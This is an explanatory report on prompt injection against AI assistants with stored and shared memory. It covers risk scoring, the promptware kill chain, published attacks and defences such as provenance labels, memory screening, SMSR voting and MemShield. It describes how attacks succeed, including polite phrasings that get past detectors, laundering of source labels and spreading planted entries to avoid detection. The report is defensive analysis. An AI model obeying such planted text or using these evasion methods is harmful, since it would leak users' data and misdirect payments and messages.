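| Across sessions | 1 | 5.8 | 8.9 |

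Moving from session memory to long-term memory adds about 0.2 points, and all three scores fall in the High band. OWASP advises assessors to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so the persistence factor would not change the order of repairs here. Persistence also affects the score somewhat through the CVSS part, where OWASP rates the damage to integrity as High because the attack permanently corrupts the agent's memory.

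None of the factors covers the number of users. The factor for interaction with other agents measures how far agents coordinate, so 40 separate assistants that read the same notes might score no higher than one. The private and shared versions of the notes assistant would then have the same uplift, although the shared version has 40 times as many expected victims.

The formula also adds less when the CVSS score is already high. A full point for persistence raises a score of 5.8 by 0.41 but a score of 9.4 by only 0.06, so the final scores bunch near the top. Three of OWASP's other examples start at 7.1, 8.7 and 9.4 and end at 9.4, 9.7 and 9.9, which are all rated Critical. A security team with many such flaws would need another way to decide which to fix first.

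Some of the factor scores are also debatable. OWASP gives the public-relations agent a full point for modifying itself, reasoning that it changes its own context when it retrieves from the database. But under OWASP's scoring guide, a full point is only for agents that can alter their tools or run code, and retrieval alone does neither. Without that point, the flaw would score 8.4, which is still High.

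AIVSS is more useful as a guide to what needs fixing. When the uplift is much larger than the original CVSS score, OWASP advises limiting the agent, for example by keeping memories for a shorter time, because repairing the underlying flaw would do little. Assessors who distrust the total score can still use the individual factors to see what needs fixing.

### OWASP's lists of risks

OWASP's better-known Top 10 lists rank kinds of risk and do not score individual flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection first in the August 2026 list for language-model applications, as they had in the two previous editions. Relatively few incidents had been recorded, so the ranking reflects expert concern as well as known damage.

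In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, meaning software in which a model takes actions. The list covers memory poisoning and cascading failures, in which one agent's error causes others, so storage and spread have their own entries instead of appearing only as details of prompt injection. According to Cyber Security News, the August list recommends using both lists once a model has tools, persistent memory and permission to act. The private and third versions of the notes assistant both meet these conditions, but the lists don't measure how much worse the third is.

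The security firm Spektion points out that AIVSS has its own catalogue of ten core risks, different from the agentic Top 10. When a report gives a flaw's place in "the OWASP top ten", the phrase could therefore refer to any of three lists.

### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues take another approach and describe how far an attack gets. Their group includes Ben Nassi, one of the creators of Morris II, and Bruce Schneier. They use the name "promptware" for injected text that behaves like malicious software, and divide its progress into seven stages:

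1. Initial access: the text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: it overcomes the model's training to refuse harmful requests.
3. Reconnaissance: it gets the model to find out which data and tools are available.
4. Persistence: it survives for later use.
5. Command and control: the assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other users, programs or devices.
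7. Actions on the objective: the assistant steals data, sends money or does whatever else the attacker wanted.

An attack can skip or combine stages in this sequence. The EchoLeak email, for instance, needed no reconnaissance because its author already knew what Copilot could do. The success formula for stored injections differs because it requires every stage to succeed.

Several stages match entries in the tracing procedure. Persistence depends on a store's lifetime, and lateral movement depends on who reads the store and where its contents are copied. Brodt and colleagues describe movement between devices as a change from 1:1 to 1:n, meaning one successful injection can compromise many systems. Their framework does not estimate n. In the workspace, n could be as high as 40, and for a self-copying injection it would depend on the reproduction number.

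In a command-and-control attack, a stored injection makes the assistant fetch new instructions, so the harmful order may not exist yet when somebody finds the stored text. An assessor who rates the text by the instructions it currently contains could judge it harmless. It is safer to rate it by the most damaging thing that any assistant reading it can do.

Brodt and colleagues applied the stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

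| Period | Attacks examined | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 13 | 9 |

The paper gives inconsistent totals for attacks with at least four stages. The abstract has "at least twenty-one", and the introduction has "at least fifteen", which is the number for the last period alone. The paper's list of individual attacks supports a total of 22. No attack had more than five stages.

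The share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 0 of 3 to 7 of 12 and then 15 of 21. Assistants gained memory and more tools during these years, so the rise is good evidence that longer attacks have become possible, but it is weaker evidence of how often they happen. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, who have more reason to publish an elaborate new attack than another simple one.

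The definition of persistence also affects the count. Brodt and colleagues include Reprompt, the attack on Copilot Personal, which persisted only for the session. Under the definition of a store used for the notes assistant, Reprompt stored nothing. Without the persistence stage, it would have four stages instead of five and would still be among the 22.

The number of stages in an attack is also a poor measure of its harm. In November 2024, somebody persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency, in an attack with only three stages. Morris II had five stages but took place in a laboratory.

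Lateral movement doesn't always mean that more people are affected, either. Eleven of the 36 attacks included it, but four of those moved by misusing permissions, which can take an attack from one program to another on the same person's device. In one of the four, a calendar invitation made Google's assistant operate smart-home devices and secretly start a video call. That attack has five stages, the same number as AgentHopper, which copies itself between coding assistants through repositories that developers share.

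## Which defences suit local, stored and shared data?

Defenders can stop an attack by blocking any one of the steps it depends on. If the injected text stays within one session, they can do little except limit what the assistant does after reading it. If the assistant saves text, they can also control what it saves and what later sessions load. If several people share the saved text, defenders must also decide whose text may reach whom.

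### Limits on a single session

The notes assistant that discards its notes can leak private email only through an exit channel, so closing those channels is the best first step. This works even if the model follows the injected text, and vendors have fixed most of the published data-theft flaws this way. But it removes features, such as images from other sites, so many products allow requests to a list of approved sites. Data can still escape if an approved site passes requests on, as Bing did in SearchLeak, or if its domain registration lapses, as in ForcedLeak. Closing channels also doesn't stop an injection from altering the notes, so a user could still sign a contract because his notes left out a penalty clause.

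Software can ask the user to confirm actions that are too useful to remove, such as sending email or paying a claim. A confirmation would have interrupted Brave's attack on Tabstack but not SearchLeak, because it would be impractical to ask users to approve every image the browser loads. A user who approves forty harmless requests a day may also stop reading them, so designers should ask only about actions that are hard to undo. Even then, a user who doesn't know the supplier's account number won't notice a false one when asked "Send this email to the accounts department?"

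Designers can use Meta's Rule of Two to decide when an assistant needs this kind of supervision. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, a person should supervise an agent, for example by approving its actions, if it needs all three of untrusted input, private data, and the power to change things or communicate externally in one session. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

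Meta's hypothetical Email-Bot needs all three, because it reads new messages from various senders, looks through the existing inbox and sends replies. A designer could let it read mail only from known contacts, keep it away from older messages, or have it write drafts for the user to send. Writing drafts adds a click per email but probably limits the bot the least.

The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't require estimating how well the model resists attacks. But it covers only one session at a time, so an assistant with memory also needs software that records which notes contain outside text.

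### Tracking where data came from

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, proposed a system called CaMeL that tracks the origin of data during a task. It keeps planning separate from reading:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for it, such as "find the supplier's account number on this page, then email it to accounts".
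2. A second model, which cannot use tools, reads the page and returns the number.
3. The software that runs the program attaches a label to the number, recording its source.
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against fixed rules. One rule might be that bank details from a website may go into an email only if the user confirms them.

Hidden text on the page cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the page. The text can still make the second model return a false number, but that number keeps its label. The design is less flexible, and somebody has to write the rules. It is a poor fit for requests such as "do whatever this email asks", where the steps depend on what the email contains.

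The labels also have to survive storage. Suppose the notes assistant uses the rule about bank details, and the user opens the supplier's page that an attacker has tampered with:

1. In March, the assistant reads the page, and the software labels the false account number "supplier's website".
2. If the user asked for the email now, he would have to confirm the number.
3. He asks only for notes. The assistant saves the number as plain text, and the label disappears when the session ends.
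4. In June, the assistant loads the note, and the software labels its contents "user's notes".
5. The rule does not cover the user's own notes, so the email goes out without a question.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) measured this kind of failure with eight models. A defence of the same general type as CaMeL let through 84% of direct attacks because it treated memory as clean.

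A defence can save the label with the note, but the label can still be lost when the text changes form. The paper calls this laundering and tests three versions of it. The assistant may summarise a note, which makes the text look like the assistant's own work. It may put the number into a trusted tool, such as a calendar, and later read it back as the calendar's data. Or the attacker may plant the number in several places, so that the copies seem to confirm one another. With laundering, 68% of attacks got past the CaMeL-like defence, and the same share got past a defence that scored how trustworthy the content seemed. A third defence, which recorded what each item was derived from, resisted the false confirmation but failed against summaries and trusted tools, and 47% of attacks got past it.

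The paper's own design fixes an item's origin when the assistant saves it and checks that origin before the assistant acts. It stopped every attack in the tests and allowed all the legitimate actions. Each check took about 1.3 millionths of a second, compared with about two seconds to have a model judge the content. However, the tests included only two kinds of legitimate action, and the same researchers devised both the laundering attacks and the defence. In an office, most notes will eventually draw on an outside document. If they all keep the outside label, the user may have to confirm almost everything. It seems better to enforce the label only for a few actions, such as payments and messages to new recipients.

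### Screening what a private store accepts

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences for memory by whether they act when the assistant saves an item, when it retrieves the item, or just before the item affects a decision. Screening an item when it is saved takes little time, about two milliseconds with the filter in *MEMSAD* (2026). A check at retrieval has to run for every question. But a filter that runs at saving cannot take the user's later questions into account. *MemPoison* tested a model as a judge of new memories and gave it only the candidate memory, its source and a short summary of the existing memory. A note that does harm only when the user asks a particular question, or only in combination with another note, can look harmless on that evidence.

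In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested screening memories both when they are saved and when they are retrieved, against an attack they call GhostWriter. The victim's assistant reads all incoming email and calendar invitations and saves memories from them. In one scenario, an email says that a colleague's address has changed. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The researchers ran 16 scenarios on five memory systems with four models. Without a defence, 98% of the attacks got into memory. On average, about 60% then changed what the assistant did.

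Each attack had a direct version and a polite one. The direct version of one email orders the reader to copy a certain address on all outgoing messages. The polite version introduces the owner of that address as a new colleague who handles records, and asks the reader to keep her informed. A model trained to filter out prompt injection caught neither style. GPT-5.4-mini, when asked to look for injections, caught 85% of the direct versions but only 6% of the polite ones. The guardrails that Xie and colleagues tested also missed most stored attacks.

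AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues propose, considers where a memory came from and what it could change. It has three levels of strictness for saving and an optional screen at retrieval. At the middle level, a model scores the memory's type, t, from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction. It also scores the origin, o, which is 1 for the user, 0.5 for a client's email, 0.2 for an untrusted email and 0 for an unknown source. The software then calculates

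vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

and rejects the memory if the result is 0.6 or more. An instruction in an untrusted email scores 0.8, so the software rejects it. The same instruction from a client scores 0.5 and gets in if it also seems useful. A false account number is a fact, so it scores 0 whoever sent it.

The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist that includes possible harm, contradictions with other memories and whether anyone could verify the claim. A bad score for possible harm is enough to reject the text. A second model then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. The table gives the results for the polite attacks, which were the hardest to detect.

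| Check before saving | Planted items that got into memory |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| A-MAC, an earlier system that judges only usefulness | 84% on average |
| AM-Sentry, lowest level | About 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 97% with GPT-5.4-mini and nearly all with Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| AM-Sentry, middle level | 71% at best with GPT-5.4-mini, 70 to 84% with Gemini |
| AM-Sentry, strictest level | 15% on average with these three models, 77% with Llama-3.1-8B |

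The retrieval screen treats stored text as data, not commands. It drops directives from untrusted sources, memories that contradict trusted information, and memories irrelevant to the question. With this screen and the strictest level combined, the attack success rate was below 12% for the three stronger models and averaged 20% for Llama. The comparison with the original 60% is slightly inexact because the paper describes success both as passing the two checks and as changing the assistant's behaviour.

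On one memory system, the defence lowered most models' scores for how closely answers matched the reference by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's score fell further because it blocked many legitimate memories. ExpeL, a system that stores past action plans instead of facts, also became less useful when the defence was stricter. These tests covered a simulated week with 32 emails and invitations, which is too short to show what a strict filter would discard over a year. The attackers did not know about the defence. An attacker who did could present the change as a plain fact or send it from a colleague's hijacked account.

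### Independent support, expiry and user review

Defending a store on the user's own device still requires knowing where its contents came from. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) claims that its local design eliminates attacks through cloud memory, because no remote agent can write to the store unless the user starts a tool. But it also concludes that detecting indirect injection requires a record of each item's provenance.

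A system can also wait for confirmation before it relies on a new item. *Before It Persists* keeps observations as provisional evidence until they have enough independent support and no conflicts. An account number from a web page might stay provisional until an invoice confirmed it. This would also delay some true information, and a private store often has only one source for a fact. *A-MemGuard* compares related memories and flags those that lead to conflicting reasoning, and reports cutting attack success by over 95%. But agreement between memories is good evidence only if they have separate sources. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard fails once an attacker adds enough consistent entries to form the consensus.

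Expiry limits how many later sessions can load an injection. If the notes assistant deleted outside text after 60 days, the false account number from March would be gone by June. Lin and colleagues warn that systems which keep recent or often-used items may preserve hostile entries and discard legitimate ones. They also describe an attack, Zombie Agents, in which later memory updates renew the planted text. The 60 days should therefore run from the day the outside text arrived, not from its last use. Some genuine information will also expire, so users will have to supply it again.

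User review can correct a memory without deleting it. In a test called PASB, which Lin and colleagues discuss, agents sometimes saved a user's claim in more confident terms than the user had used, and editing those notes made the agents rely on them less. Users are unlikely to reread hundreds of notes, so review is more realistic for the few that can change a payment or a recipient. The review should show the source beside each note.

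### What SMSR guarantees

A better attack could worsen AM-Sentry's results. The two-part defence in *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) instead sets a mathematical limit on how often planted memories can change an answer, however persuasive their wording.

The first defence is a signature, a short code that the server calculates from the text, the session, the time and a secret key when the system saves a memory. At retrieval, the system ignores any memory whose code is wrong. This cut the success rate of attackers who wrote directly into the database from 93–100% to zero. The defence depends on the key staying secret and every legitimate memory passing through the signing server. The signature proves that the system saved a memory, but not where the text came from. If a hostile web page gets the assistant to save a note, the system signs that note too.

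The second part deals with planted memories that have valid signatures. For each question, the system finds the 20 most relevant memories, draws five at random and generates an answer from them. It does this five times, and a model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. The system returns an answer with the most common label. If one of the 20 memories is planted, each draw has a 25% chance of including it. In the worst case, every draw that includes it produces a malicious answer. The chance that this happens in at least three of the five draws is

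10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

In 450 trials, Sharma measured an attack success rate of 8.0% with the defence in place. When an ordinary user planted the memory by talking to the assistant, the defence reduced the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. A consensus check modelled on A-MemGuard did at least as well against directly planted memories, with a success rate of 3.8%, but it has no guaranteed limit.

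The limit rises quickly with the number of planted memories among the 20, to 40.2% for two and 68.4% for three. To keep it near 10%, the system has to retrieve about 19 memories for each planted one. In a store with only ten honest memories, three planted ones succeeded in 92.7% of trials. Developers therefore need quotas or duplicate checks to stop an attacker from adding many entries.

The labels are a more serious difficulty because each of the 15 test scenarios came with a known correct answer and a known false one, which a company would not have for most questions. If a model could recognise a false expense limit without that help, the system could reject the answer without holding a vote. The proof is also incomplete because it counts only cases where malicious answers get at least three votes. With three possible labels, a malicious answer could tie for first place with two votes,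 and the published procedure has no rule for ties.

SMSR needs ten model calls per question instead of one. Accuracy on harmless questions fell from 90% to 85%, but there were only 80 trials across four set-ups. If each set-up had 20, the difference is a single question. By the same arithmetic, a correct account number stored in only one of the 20 memories would appear in a majority of the draws just 10.4% of the time. SMSR therefore seems better suited to a company store in which many entries repeat the same policy than to one person's notebook.

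### Permissions in a shared store

Giving each user a separate store prevents one user's notes from reaching another's assistant, and *MemLeak* found that this also blocks accidental disclosure. However, colleagues can then no longer benefit from one another's work. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) observes that current multi-agent frameworks either share everything, which leaks private information, or isolate each agent, which stops knowledge from passing between agents. It calls database-style permissions for such memory a natural but unexplored compromise.

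Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, had in fact already proposed something close to this. Their scheme has a private tier, which only the user who produced a memory can see, and a shared tier. Each memory carries a permanent record of its time, the user who contributed it, the agents that produced it and the resources they used, such as a database. When agent a serves user u at time t, the memories available are

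M(u, a, t) = {m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)}

A(m) is the set of agents that helped produce memory m, and R(m) is the set of resources they used. A(u, t) is the set of agents that user u may call at time t, and R(a, t) is the set of resources that agent a may open at time t. The user must have access to every agent in A(m), and the agent serving the user must have access to every resource in R(m).

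Suppose a finance agent writes a shared note from the payroll database. An intern who is not allowed to call the finance agent never receives that note through his own assistant. If a manager moves from finance to sales and loses access to the finance agent, he also loses the note, because the system checks his current permissions. Separate write policies can remove names or keep certain content out of the shared tier. *AIM* (2026) similarly builds its permissions into the search index, so other users' searches cannot reach a private memory and no model has to decide whether to withhold it.

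These rules are much better at preventing leaks than at stopping injections. If every agent may open public web pages, a note made from the supplier's tampered page could pass the test for all 40 members, while the payroll note reaches only a few. Under these permissions, the material that outsiders can most easily write spreads furthest. The scheme's records could also support a rule that restricts public material, letting notes based on public web pages inform an answer but not trigger a payment.

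The assistant's authority needs a limit too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf the agent acts. In the shop example, that person is the customer who wrote the ticket, so the support agent should search the database with the customer's rights. This limit would not have stopped EchoLeak, which took only data that the employee could already open.

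### Approval and coordinated entries

Permissions determine who can read or write notes, but not which notes should be shared. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats that as a separate decision. One option is to keep new notes private until somebody approves them.

*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a shared workspace where people have different roles. Owners control it, stewards can edit it, and viewers can ask questions and work with their own data but cannot change the shared version. Edits stay in a separate draft. If three of the notes workspace's 40 members were owners or stewards and the rest were viewers, the number who could change the common notes would fall from 40 to three. Outsiders could still write to the notes through documents that those three opened, but not through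 documents opened only by viewers.

Software can enforce part of the approval process. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) gives each memory a scope, a record of its origin and a state such as "promotable" or "quarantined", and can block it at retrieval as well as before sharing. Human approval delays useful notes. It also fails when a false line looks routine, so the approver should see the outside source as well as the colleague's name.

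An approver who sees one note at a time may also miss several that support one another. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look for such groups by their metadata. In their example, a user asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, and the assistant retrieves four entries. Three claim that the answer is yes, and the same writer added them within four seconds in the same session. The software calculates three figures without reading the text:

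- Three of the six possible pairs of entries are close together in time, which gives 0.50.
- The four entries have only two writers, which gives 0.50.
- Three of the four entries come from the same session, which gives 0.75.

The combined score is 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the group without calling a model. If the score were below the threshold, MemShield would use a model to evaluate each entry separately.

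In tests with four models, a judge on its own caught 38% of the coordinated attacks, and MemShield caught 99%. Its metadata check alone also caught 99%, so the judge added nothing measurable here. Deshmukh and colleagues report that MemShield needed 67.8% fewer calls to the judge, but this is largely because two-thirds of the test cases contained an attack, and most of those never reached the judge. In ordinary use, almost every question would retrieve honest entries, and the published algorithm would send nearly all of them to the judge.

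False alarms would also be a burden. Deshmukh and Das give a rate of at most about 8.2% in their abstract, but the conference slides report 9.6%. At the higher rate, an office that asked 400 questions a day would get about 38 false alarms a day. The rate might be higher still with real notes, because a colleague who writes up a meeting in three quick entries produces the same pattern as the attacker in the sandwich example.

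Attackers can also avoid the pattern that MemShield detects. Detection fell to 87% when they spread the entries over time, 73% when they used different writers, and 47% when they disguised all three signals. MemShield is not designed to detect a single planted entry, so it would miss one false account number that a colleague's assistant had saved in good faith.

### What isolation gives up

All these controls keep some notes away from some assistants, and they can exclude useful notes as easily as hostile ones. *GateMem* (2026) tested shared-memory agents with 2,218 checks in 91 long conversations. Across a range of systems and models, it found a consistent tension between giving people the information they were entitled to, withholding the rest, and forgetting what someone had asked the agent to delete. Patlan and colleagues found a similar drawback when they grouped users by task, as fewer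 Slack tasks succeeded.

Isolation can also remove a protection, because a user with a separate store has fewer honest notes to compete with a planted one. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues found that existing honest records make an attack much less effective, and SMSR's limit improves as the pool of relevant memories grows. Complete separation is therefore the right choice for passwords and personal details, which are of little use to colleagues. Common procedures are better candidates for a shared store, because many people use them.

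### Cleaning up after an attack

If the injected text exists only in one session, ending the session removes it. The owner still has to check what the assistant did before then, and may need to change a leaked password or remove a program the assistant installed.

The owner of a private store must find the planted item and delete it, along with anything the assistant derived from it. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which agents learned new skills from earlier ones. Deleting the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Deleting all the skills derived from them as well recovered more, but not all of it. Deleting derived items requires a record that links each summary to its sources. Without one, the owner can restore a copy of the whole memory from before the attack. For the notes assistant, restoring a copy from February would remove the false account number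 but also all the genuine notes since then, and it might bring back information the owner had later asked to delete. Afterwards, the owner should ask about the supplier in a new session to check that the number is gone.

A shared store requires more work, because other people's assistants may already have acted on the item. The administrator should first quarantine it, to keep a copy as evidence while preventing more assistants from reading it. Next, he needs to find out which assistants loaded it. A provenance record shows who wrote a note but not who read it, so the system must also log retrievals. If the 40 members have had three sessions each, the log may narrow the 120 sessions to the five or ten that loaded the false number. He can then ask the bank to stop payments, correct the emails that repeated the number and warn everyone who received them. Some harm is permanent, such as the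 leak of private data to the attacker's server.

| Condition | First defence | Remaining risk | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session, on a device or a server | Close exit channels, and require confirmation for acts that are hard to undo | False or incomplete answers, and leaks through approved sites | End the session, check what the assistant did, and change any exposed passwords |
| Private store, on a device or a server | Save each item's origin with it, and check that origin before consequential acts | False facts from sources that seem trustworthy, and labels lost in summaries | Delete the item and everything derived from it, or restore an earlier copy |
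| Shared store | Separate private material by user, limit each assistant to the requester's authority, and require approval before a note becomes common | A plausible false note that the approver accepts | Quarantine the item, trace its readers, undo their assistants' actions where possible, and notify them |
| Shared store whose readers can send text elsewhere | The same, with confirmation before an assistant posts or sends anything | Copies in mailboxes, documents and repositories outside the store | The same, and find and remove the copies before they spread further |
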